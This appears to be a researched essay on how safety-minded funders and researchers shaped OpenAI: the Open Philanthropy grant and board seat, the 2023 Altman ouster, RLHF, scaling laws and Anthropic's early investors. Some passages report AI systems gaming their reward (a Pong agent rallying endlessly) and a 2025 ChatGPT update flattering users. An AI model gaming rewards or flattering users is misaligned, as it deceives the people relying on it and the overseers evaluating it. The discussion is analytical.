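Still, the advisers were right about OpenAI's importance. In early 2017 it was a young charity with fewer than a hundred staff, and backing it as one of the two labs most likely to matter was an impressive forecast. Personal ties to OpenAI make it harder to trust the other half of the judgement, that its leaders were "highly value-aligned" with the funder, because people are poorly placed to judge the intentions of an organisation where their housemates work.

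### How Karnofsky used the seat

Very little is public about what Karnofsky did on the board. When someone asked on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Moskovitz replied that he wasn't sure what he could legally share. He said that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to establish what difference any one director makes. Another commenter recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to positive changes, which she could not describe because of confidentiality agreements.

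*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a July 2017 message from Brockman to Musk, sent four months after the three-year grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, was announced. Brockman outlined a path in which OpenAI would remain a research nonprofit until the end of 2017 and become a for-profit company working on research and hardware in 2018. By September, Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan, according to the message in the archive in which Zilis described Karnofsky's possible larger gift.

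OpenAI did drop the plan that week, but probably mainly because of Musk's ultimatum rather than Karnofsky's displeasure. A large gift from Open Philanthropy would have made it easier to stay a charity, since OpenAI has said that Brockman and Sutskever were open to staying one if they could raise enough. No such gift followed, and in March 2019, with Karnofsky on the board, OpenAI set up its capped-profit company after all. It is not public whether he opposed the decision, supported it or bargained for some of its terms, such as the cap on investors' returns.

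In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of its computing power over four years on controlling superintelligence, and a commenter on the EA Forum thought this showed that the grant had paid off. Will Aldred, replying in the thread that Remmelt (2023) began with *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, pointed out that the promise covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured. Aldred noted that the computing power used to train models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total supply grew that fast, a fifth of what it had in 2023 would be less than 0.1% of what it had four years later. Karnofsky had also left the board nearly two years before the promise, so it is weak evidence about his influence.

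### Toner and the attempt to remove Altman

Karnofsky gave up the board seat in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic, a direct competitor. He invited Helen Toner to replace him, according to the Wikipedia article *Helen Toner*, and OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment on 8 September. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and was director of strategy at a Washington policy centre established with its funding. Altman welcomed her "emphasis on safety".

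Karnofsky's recommendation for his successor evidently counted for a lot, but OpenAI seems to have been free to ignore it. The published terms of the grant mention no right to name a successor, and Karnofsky later described the grant as buying a seat "for a few years". Many people assumed, however, that Open Philanthropy owned the seat and had simply filled it.

Two years later, in November 2023, Toner joined three other directors in removing Altman as chief executive: Sutskever, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. They also took Brockman off the board. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Sutskever changed sides, and Altman was back within five days. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the trial of Musk's lawsuit that McCauley, who had joined the board in November 2018 feeling "cautiously optimistic", resigned after Altman's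 return. Toner also left.

Open Philanthropy's grant paid for a board seat that Karnofsky held and later passed to Toner, who voted to fire Altman. Toner would probably not have been on the board if Karnofsky had never joined it, but how much her vote mattered depends on who would have been there instead. The board had six members, and four voted against the other two, Altman and Brockman. If Toner's seat had been empty and everyone else had voted the same way, Altman would still have lost by three to two. If one of his supporters had held it, the vote would have been tied.

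Helen Toner's presence on the board may also have mattered because she had co-written a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. Altman confronted her about it in the weeks before the board voted to remove him. One theory popular on the forums is that he was trying to replace her with directors he preferred, and that his opponents acted first. If so, the dispute was partly over whether a safety-minded director could criticise the company in public, which is close to the role Open Philanthropy had paid for.

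The directors gave a different reason for removing Altman. At the 2026 trial, former board members testified that they had acted over a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The directors had an interest in showing that they acted on evidence rather than ideology, but people with no connection to the funder had similar complaints. Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. She is not neutral either, because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

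Complaints from inside the company seem to have counted most. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a press report from the trial, says that Sutskever and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, complained about Altman's management before his firing. Murati did not want him removed, however, and testified that she had pressed the board for a fuller justification and had feared that the company would fall apart.

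The grant helped give a board seat to one of the four directors who voted to remove Sam Altman, but Altman's own colleagues supplied much of the case against him. Open Philanthropy therefore does not deserve all the credit for the attempt to remove him or all the blame for its failure.

The episode is more damaging to the theory behind the grant. The charity's directors formally had as much power over OpenAI as anyone could have, including the right to dismiss its chief executive. When they used that right, the company's staff and the investors it needed were able to undo the decision in less than a week. A donor in 2017 could hardly have foreseen the details, but the founders were already discussing how to raise hundreds of millions of dollars, and money on that scale was likely to bring in people with more influence than a charity's directors.

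One commenter on the EA Forum thought the grant had been reasonable and that the real mistake was losing the board seat. He was surprised that people worried about AI had put so little effort into keeping it. This seems a little unfair to Karnofsky, who could not easily have stayed on the board while his wife ran a rival. But it is a good criticism of the arrangement, which depended on one man whose closest personal ties were to people who might leave OpenAI and later did.

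### The missing review

Open Philanthropy had promised to check whether the grant was working. It planned an informal review each year and a deeper one when the three years were up, to help it decide whether to renew. Its published account listed three questions to follow up:

- Had the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, or to the funder's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups?
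- How far did its leaders agree with Open Philanthropy about the risks?

Open Philanthropy would base its renewal decision on whether OpenAI looked like a significant force for reducing risk, or whether its own involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one.

By 2020 anyone could see that OpenAI was still a leading lab. Answering the other two questions required inside knowledge, and Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published its answers. One reader searched its website and the EA Forum for the promised review and found nothing. He also saw no further grants to OpenAI in Open Philanthropy's database, and concluded that OpenAI had failed the test.

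That is possible, but Open Philanthropy might also have stopped paying even if it was delighted with the results. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm in 2019 and Microsoft had begun investing, so another $10 million a year from a charity would have achieved very little. The silence is consistent with both explanations.

Open Philanthropy published a detailed and fairly self-critical assessment of its $1.2 million contribution to the Future of Life Institute's research competition, one twenty-fifth the size of the OpenAI grant, but not the review it had promised of the OpenAI grant itself. A competition is easier to assess in public, because its winners write papers and the funder has no duty of confidentiality. A director sees confidential plans and has a legal duty to the organisation, so he can't publish a frank account of its leaders' weaknesses while he sits on its board. A funder that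 buys influence through a board seat therefore gives up much of its ability to prove that it had influence. Open Philanthropy could have said so when it promised the review, or explained later why none had appeared.

### Would OpenAI have managed without the money?

Moskovitz gave the fullest public defence of the grant in the same EA Forum discussion. He thought critics wrongly believed that Open Philanthropy had helped bring OpenAI into existence, and he put the probability that the lab would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He is right about this, since OpenAI had opened more than a year before the grant was announced, and few serious critics dispute it. Their worry, as another commenter told him, is that without the grant OpenAI would have had less money or accepted worse terms from someone else, and so would have moved more slowly.

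After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, Moskovitz thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, then created its for-profit company and raised its next round before 2019. Alternatively, the original donors might have given more. He hoped Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed AI down, and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped AI up.

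The first half of this is plausible. OpenAI's leaders were planning a for-profit company within months of the grant, and by January 2018 they had considered issuing a cryptocurrency to raise money. Brockman told Musk that month that people he and Sutskever had convinced about AGI were willing to donate and had a "very large appetite" for investing. Without the $30 million, OpenAI would have had a stronger reason to take their money.

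There is less reason to think that other donors would have replaced the grant. Moskovitz pointed out that the founders could in theory draw on pledges of up to $1 billion, including Musk's, but the charity received only a fraction of that sum. In September 2017 Altman told Zilis that he saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars in donations, but was unsure about more. By that estimate, $30 million was a large part of what OpenAI could realistically expect.

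Another commenter argued that the money might have mattered because research is unpredictable. He compared a lab like OpenAI to someone drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, each with perhaps a 1% chance of a spectacular result that would attract far larger investors. Under these illustrative numbers, the grant's effect depends on how much other money the lab has. With no other money, $30 million buys thirty draws and a 26% chance of at least one success. A lab that already has $105 million, roughly what OpenAI's other donors gave in total, has a 65% chance without the grant and 74% with it. A lab with $1 billion is almost certain to succeed either way, so the grant makes almost no difference.

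Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. He had been on the board of Vicarious, which was a pure research lab for most of its existence, and had watched it raise several rounds by telling a good story and showing small signs of progress. On that view, OpenAI could keep going without a spectacular result if it persuaded someone to put in another $30 million, on whatever terms were available, before its money ran out.

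Moskovitz has the stronger argument, given how many people wanted to invest in OpenAI by early 2018. But the terms of funding also matter. OpenAI's founders were negotiating with Musk over control, and he later wanted to attach the lab to Tesla. Founders who are running out of money find it harder to refuse such offers. Without the grant, OpenAI might have become a for-profit company a year sooner, as Moskovitz supposes, or it might have become part of Tesla. It is hard to guess how quickly AI would have advanced if Tesla had absorbed OpenAI.

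The commenter who had raised the possibility of worse terms also asked why OpenAI would give away a board seat if it had easier ways to raise money. Moskovitz, who has founded and funded companies, replied that large early backers normally get a seat and that a friendly company gives up little by offering one. He remembered Altman's attitude as roughly "we'd love to have you", and thought Altman would not have minded a refusal. His account makes it less likely that the grant rescued OpenAI. It also makes the seat seem less valuable, because founders do not usually give away real power so casually.

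The grant was not a trivial sum for OpenAI. Its $10 million a year could have paid 36 people at the $275,000 salary OpenAI offered its founding team. The lab was planning for a staff of 80 in January 2018, so the grant could have covered close to half of the salaries, with nothing left for computers.

The money was probably important to OpenAI's budget for a year or two but fairly easy to replace with investment. If so, it can't have changed the pace of AI by much, which counts against both Moskovitz's hope that it slowed AI down and his critics' fear that it sped AI up. The founders began planning a for-profit company when they already had the grant, so they evidently still needed far more money.

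### The endorsement

Another criticism concerns the endorsement the grant implied more than the money. Open Philanthropy was the best-known funder concerned about AI risk, so its support made OpenAI look like a good place to work for people with similar concerns. Ben Hoffman warned of something like this in 2017.

An AI safety researcher commenting in Remmelt's thread called the grant quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had made, because the board seat had bought influence cheaply and made OpenAI put more emphasis on alignment. The main drawback he could imagine was that the grant encouraged effective altruists to work there. He guessed that people with such motives had brought advanced AI closer by six months to three years, much more than $30 million could have done, but he thought their safety work and influence probably made up for it. Another commenter, Nick Laing, objected that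 the researcher and Open Philanthropy had both ignored the danger that the grant itself sped up the race. The two then discussed how much extra attention to alignment would outweigh a slight speed-up.

The researcher did not think the grant was responsible for most of those people joining OpenAI, and its estimated effect depends on the share attributed to it. If their work brought AI forward by a year, and the grant's endorsement accounted for 5% of that, the grant brought AI forward by about eighteen days. At 30%, it would be more than three months. Nobody has surveyed OpenAI's early staff to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

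The share may have been modest. Amodei and Christiano were at OpenAI before the announcement and probably attracted safety researchers more than any donor did. Remmelt also lists 80,000 Hours' job recommendations as a separate form of support for the labs. But these influences were not independent. Someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI in 2018 might have been reassured that a well-known sceptic of weak charities was on its board, and might have heard about the job from an adviser who was reassured by the same thing.

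### Karnofsky's own assessment

In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky how he thought about the risk that his giving might do harm, and mentioned the OpenAI grant. Karnofsky did not accept that it was an example. He agreed that faster progress in AI was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. This was a clear change from 2016, when he had not listed faster progress among his reservations. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents, and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place.

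He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's record. Even if OpenAI had done harm, the grant had given Open Philanthropy a part in its early decisions, and he thought that influence had been worth having. The distinction is fair, but showing that the influence outweighed the help OpenAI got from the money would take examples of those decisions, and he gave none.

His overall verdict is garbled in the transcript, which has him saying that he doesn't look back on the grant "as one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". The "don't" is probably an error, and he meant that the grant was one of the better ones. He had just been defending it, and his next sentence, beginning with "but", conceded that many of Open Philanthropy's other efforts had not worked out. The other possibility is that the comma should be "and", in which case he placed the grant somewhere in the middle.

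Patel released the interview on 3 January 2023 but seems to have recorded it earlier. In it, Karnofsky named Sam Bankman-Fried as a billionaire interested in doing as much good as possible. He is unlikely to have said that after Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. If the interview took place before the collapse, it also came before the release of ChatGPT. Either way, it came well before the board tried to remove Altman. Neither Karnofsky nor the funder seems to have published a fuller assessment since.

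Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that a frontier company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that others might copy, trying out policies that governments could later require, and gathering data on what advanced AI can do. This is largely the old case for getting close to a leading lab, though he now works inside one instead of visiting once a week. His choice suggests he still believes in the approach, though not necessarily in OpenAI.

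Christiano, Karnofsky's former housemate, has returned to OpenAI in a role similar to Karnofsky's old one. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on that board. No donor had to pay for the appointment, which the Foundation linked to commitments OpenAI had made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured.

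In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think OpenAI, or the industry, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. To avoid seeming to endorse OpenAI, he wrote that his decision to join was neither praise nor criticism of its safety practices. He asked the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, but outsiders cannot yet judge Karnofsky's four and a half years on the board that way.

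## Safety researchers' work on human feedback and scaling at OpenAI

In June 2017, three months after Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, two of Open Philanthropy's advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, helped publish a method for training AI systems on people's judgements. OpenAI later used this method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make ChatGPT. Amodei also led the work on GPT-3, the language model that came before ChatGPT. Both men were trying to make AI safer, but some people who share their fears think they and like-minded colleagues brought dangerous AI closer, and by more than any donor did.

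### How human feedback works

A reinforcement learning system can take its reward from a video game's score, but nobody knows how to write a reward formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A slightly wrong formula can lead the system to cheat, as in Karnofsky's example of the reward sensor. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead had the system learn its reward from people.

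They used two neural networks. One controls an agent, for example by moving the joints of a simulated robot. The other predicts how much a person would like what the agent does. Training repeats four steps, which in practice run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long.
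3. A person marks which clip in each pair is better, or that they are equally good or impossible to compare.
4. The software adjusts the reward predictor to fit the person's choices.

The predictor gives each clip a total reward. If two clips have totals *A* and *B*, it estimates the chance that a person prefers the first as eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ). With totals of 2 and 1, this is 73%. If the person picks the second clip, the software raises the second clip's total relative to the first's. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

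In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 human comparisons made in less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent. On eight simple robotics tasks, with about 700 human comparisons each, the agent nearly matched one that had access to the reward.

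The researchers trained agents on seven Atari games, using about 5,500 human comparisons for each, and the results were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so the differences between the two methods are rough estimates.

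The method's low cost mattered as much as its scores. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did, and 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. The experiments also gave an early warning that an agent could earn high reward from the predictor by behaving in ways no person would choose. In a test where a program stood in for the human judges and gave all its feedback at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the ball going back and forth endlessly.

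Christiano and colleagues argued that telling machines what people really want would be a significant step towards aligning them, and would also let reinforcement learning tackle many tasks that had been out of reach. The method was therefore both safety work and capabilities work from the beginning. OpenAI, founded only eighteen months earlier as a counterweight to Google, developed it jointly with Google's DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg co-wrote the paper.

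### From backflips to ChatGPT

Christiano explained his motives in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a January 2023 post. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences, and train it to act in ways they rated highly. He wanted to work on the problems he expected once people could no longer tell good actions from bad, or if a system behaved well only until it was strong enough to stop obeying. One proposed remedy was debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides who is right.

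In 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that learning from human judgements was too expensive to work, so they had no interest in how it might fail later. He built RLHF partly to overcome this objection. He had considered using simulated feedback, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

Paul Christiano wanted to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language straight away. In mid-2017 he built a prototype with Alec Radford, who later created the first GPT, but it was not good enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and built a larger team, which finished its first language project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team improved the method until it seemed ready for products.

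Language models like GPT-3 learn to predict the next piece of text, which is not the same as doing what someone asks. When researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it replied with three more suggestions for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fixed much of this problem in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The next two stages applied the backflip method to text. The contractors ranked the model's own answers, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model would score highly.

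The contractors preferred the new model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT's output contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training run used about one-sixtieth of the computing needed to train GPT-3.

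"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback," the InstructGPT paper from OpenAI's alignment team, concluded that spending more on alignment was at that point a better way to help customers than training larger models. This is good news for safety researchers because it gives companies a commercial reason to pay for alignment. But it also makes it hard to argue that the research had no effect on OpenAI's business. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slightly different data collection.

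### Why safety researchers built larger models

Karen Hao, one of the few journalists to have gained access to OpenAI (Scientific American, *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, 2025), writes in *Empire of AI* that Amodei turned to language because he wanted to take human feedback beyond toy problems. He told her in 2019 that he needed a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Radford's first GPT was too limited, so Radford gathered more data while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger versions, ending in 2019 with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

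The next model was riskier, because OpenAI had already warned that people might misuse GPT-2. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, and Altman agreed. Being ahead would give OpenAI time to make the model safe before a more reckless company built one. This was a smaller version of Hassabis's plan for DeepMind, and it had the same weakness, since it only worked if rivals stayed behind.

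Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 processors of a new supercomputer from Microsoft, at a time when researchers elsewhere considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) reported that OpenAI gave the project 50–60% of its computing power and that it cost tens of millions of dollars. Jack Clark, a colleague who later co-founded Anthropic with him, told the newsletter that Amodei assumed the technology would work. Clark said that anyone who expects AI to become as smart as a person will worry about safety. The same belief also makes larger models look like the obvious thing to build.

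In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues put numbers on that belief in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured the loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. When nothing else limits a model, the loss is proportional to *N*^−0.076, where *N* is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. Ten times as much computing, used well, lowers it by about 11%. Each gain is small, but some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude and showed no sign of levelling off. A lab could estimate how well a huge model would predict text before paying to train it. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, and Amodei provided guidance.

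The OpenAI researchers also advised that a lab with ten times the computing power should make its model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much data. Researchers at DeepMind, a direct rival, later built on this result and corrected it, finding that the two should grow at about the same rate. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traced much of the disagreement to how each group had counted parameters.

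*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3 four months after the scaling paper. With 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier model of its type, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues had expected larger models to be better at this, partly because of the smooth trend Kaplan and colleagues had found.

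### Did publication alert competitors?

Critics argue that people who wanted more time for safety research should not have published work showing how to make faster progress. A company deciding whether to spend tens of millions of dollars on a language model could learn from one paper how much the model's predictions would improve, and from the other what the model might be able to do.

Hao's reporting supports part of the charge. After OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, DeepMind put more resources into large language models, and researchers at Google and Meta asked their bosses to do the same. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, proposed pooling the division's computing power to train one giant model. But Google's leaders declined until ChatGPT frightened them, and Meta's were not interested. Chinese companies treated large models as one more research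 project. Publication seems to have alerted researchers much more than the executives who controlled the budgets.

That weakens both the charge about publication and a common defence of the scaling work, that another company would soon have done it anyway. If Google's leaders would not commit to a giant model after seeing GPT-3, they were unlikely to have built one first. Hao concludes that only OpenAI, with its rich founders, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money, would have bet so much on scaling before ChatGPT.

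This probably goes too far. Brown and colleagues listed the models that held the size record between GPT-2 and GPT-3: Nvidia's with 8 billion parameters, Google's with 11 billion and Microsoft's with 17 billion. The largest model had grown about elevenfold in the year after GPT-2. At that pace, another company would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in early 2021, about nine months after OpenAI did. The true lead may have been longer, because those companies were perhaps reacting to GPT-2, and each tenfold increase is harder to pay for than the last. A nine-month lead in model size also would not necessarily bring AGI nine months closer.

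### Christiano and Habryka on the effect of ChatGPT

The most detailed public argument about the speed-up was in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, two months after ChatGPT came out. Christiano had written that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would certainly have developed RLHF by the time it was worth much money.

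His main opponent was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, because he saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

Habryka also doubted that anyone else had been about to do the same. He argued that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF except Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI. He put that gap at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, which helps his case. DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. But Irving had helped to build it, so it is poor evidence that people with no link to Christiano's team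 would have done so.

Christiano thought ChatGPT had caused such a stir because the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and now anyone could try one in a free chat window. He thought people would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He also complained that if every important event got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the credit would add up to far more than everything that had happened in AI.

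To explain his estimate, Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion and guessed that such totals vary by about 50% from year to year. If half of that variation depends on which products succeed, products account for $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would have to be responsible for 8–20% of this to account for $10 billion of investment, which he thought reasonable for the biggest AI product in years. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF.

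Much of the disagreement about the $10 billion then disappeared, because Christiano had been using a narrower definition of AI investment. He accepted an increase of 2–5%. He also pointed out a flaw in his own complaint. Because the variances of independent effects add up, rather than their sizes, a hundred independent events could each move investment by $10 billion while the total typically varied by only $100 billion.

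They still disagreed about how much the extra spending would speed up progress. If progress were proportional to spending, an extra 2–5% for one year would save one to two and a half weeks. Christiano guessed that a one-year increase would save less than a week and a lasting increase would save one to two weeks. He allowed for diminishing returns and for progress also depending on people. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT as a whole sped up progress by one to four weeks.

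Habryka thought that money attracted by ChatGPT would go much more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, so he gave each dollar three to five times the weight. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. Habryka then allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse, which brought his estimate to 8–16 weeks. A few days later, when analysts called ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application in history, he raised his estimate of its impact by 50%, though he did not restate the number of weeks.

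| Whose estimate | Cause | How much sooner AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | 2–5% more investment in AI | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | Release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | Release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Habryka | RLHF's share of that, at half or more | At least 4–8 weeks |
| A safety researcher on the EA Forum | Everyone at OpenAI with similar motives | 6 months to 3 years |

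In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his own work had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over four years. At 0.3%, that is a little over four days. Habryka's figure for RLHF is at least six times larger, partly because he doubted that anyone would have found a substitute for it.

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that insulted and threatened people. Another commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Habryka took this as a sign that RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it could not. Christiano replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, pointing out that it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. A third commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent terrible ones, which may decide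 whether a company dares to release it.

John Schulman led the team that developed ChatGPT, as Manke noted in an interview with him for Berkeley News. In 2024 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a single round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. He said several rounds, with people editing the model's own answers, could have come "pretty close", though this would have taken considerable work. He also said the chat format helped because contractors had a clear idea of how a helpful robot should behave.

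This supports Christiano's claim that OpenAI had an alternative, although the alternative also relied on people correcting the model and, in Schulman's words, looked "a bit more like RL". Habryka was probably right that RLHF made ChatGPT easier to release, but probably wrong to give it half the credit. His estimate of ChatGPT's overall effect could still be right, since nobody can check how much of the investment that followed went towards AGI.

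### The people and the money

The largest estimate in the table comes from the safety researcher who defended Open Philanthropy's grant in Remmelt's thread. He gave no calculation and said his figure was higher than those of most people he talked to. Some critics guess that OpenAI brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, but that guess is about a product, not AGI.

The researcher's estimate of six months, or about 26 weeks, is far more than either man's estimate for ChatGPT, but it covered much more than RLHF. Christiano thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was their part in training language models. Schulman's career supports that argument. He was not fully convinced by GPT-2 and moved his team to language models only after GPT-3, so Amodei's project helped redirect the people who went on to build ChatGPT.

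There are good reasons to agree with the researcher that the people mattered more than the donations. Amodei directed the GPT-3 project, which alone cost tens of millions of dollars, a sum comparable to Open Philanthropy's whole grant. The researchers also brought in money. Hao reports that Bill Gates was the last person at Microsoft to resist its first investment in OpenAI. In April 2019 a small group flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which impressed him just enough for the deal to go ahead. Microsoft invested $1 billion, over thirty times the grant.

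Without Amodei, OpenAI would probably still have built something like GPT-3, though perhaps later or in smaller steps. Sutskever wanted to test his own ideas about scaling, Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Altman wanted to pursue the most ambitious project possible. It seems possible that everyone with safety motives together brought such a model forward by six months, but three years is hard to believe because Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were already building larger models.

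### What human feedback gave safety

RLHF solved a real problem. In the 2000s, people who worried about AI could not see how anyone would write human values into a machine as a formula. By 2022, a company could train a model to be more helpful and truthful without such a formula. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda by Jan Leike and others, proposed building on RLHF by using AI assistants trained this way to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone.

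RLHF's main weakness is that it rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much because they had told the contractors to reward humility. The model also accepted a false premise when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and offered several theories. It followed instructions even when they were harmful, and when asked for a toxic answer, it gave a much more toxic one than GPT-3 did.

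The problem got worse when millions of users began rating the model's answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because the model had started flattering people and endorsing their bad ideas. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This failure was mild, visible and reversible, but a model that had learned to hide its mistakes from its raters would be much harder to catch.

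Critics also fear that RLHF covers up deeper problems by making models look better behaved than they are. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that if it were unavailable, companies would hide the same symptoms with cruder fixes. He is probably right about the companies. But he did not claim that RLHF would be enough for much more capable systems, and when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, he still thought the industry was not on track to make the risk acceptable.

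The commercial value of this kind of work has become clearer. GPT-4's rating against other models rose by about 100 points, and Schulman said that later training, including reinforcement learning, accounted for most of the rise. On the rating scale used in chess, a gain of that size means winning about 64% of comparisons with the original version. Anthropic's chatbot Claude won admirers in 2023 for a personality that Big Technology called an outgrowth of the company's safety work, and Clark said this was when Anthropic began to grow quickly. But labs no longer depend on human feedback for all such gains. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a model's reasoning could improve when software rewarded it for correct answers to maths and programming problems.

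Habryka noticed a tension in the usual defence of RLHF, which is that other people were about to develop it anyway. If so, its inventors did little harm but also little good, yet people had told him that their own work on it made a real difference. Christiano's answer is that his team developed RLHF before it was worth much money, which let safety researchers start early on harder problems, and that companies would have had it by the time they needed it in any case.

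Most of the harder work had to wait. Christiano had expected methods like debate to give interesting results on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He called this the most compelling argument against his impact, because safety researchers could have let someone else develop RLHF and spent those years on methods that suited smaller models. They learned how to turn an alignment idea into a working system, but they could not use much of the head start that was supposed to justify the risk.

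## The safety-minded investors behind Anthropic

Dario Amodei left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders, and in 2021 he and several former colleagues started Anthropic. Many of them had worked on GPT-3 or the scaling laws. They said they would put safety first, and their first investors included people who feared the technology the company was about to build. In November 2026 the company's stock market value was about $1.5 trillion, and one of those investors responded by asking it to slow down.

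### The first round

Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million series A, and Moskovitz also invested. Remmelt, the critic who started the forum thread about OpenAI's funding, says that Karnofsky, who was married to one of Anthropic's founders, had advised Moskovitz to invest.

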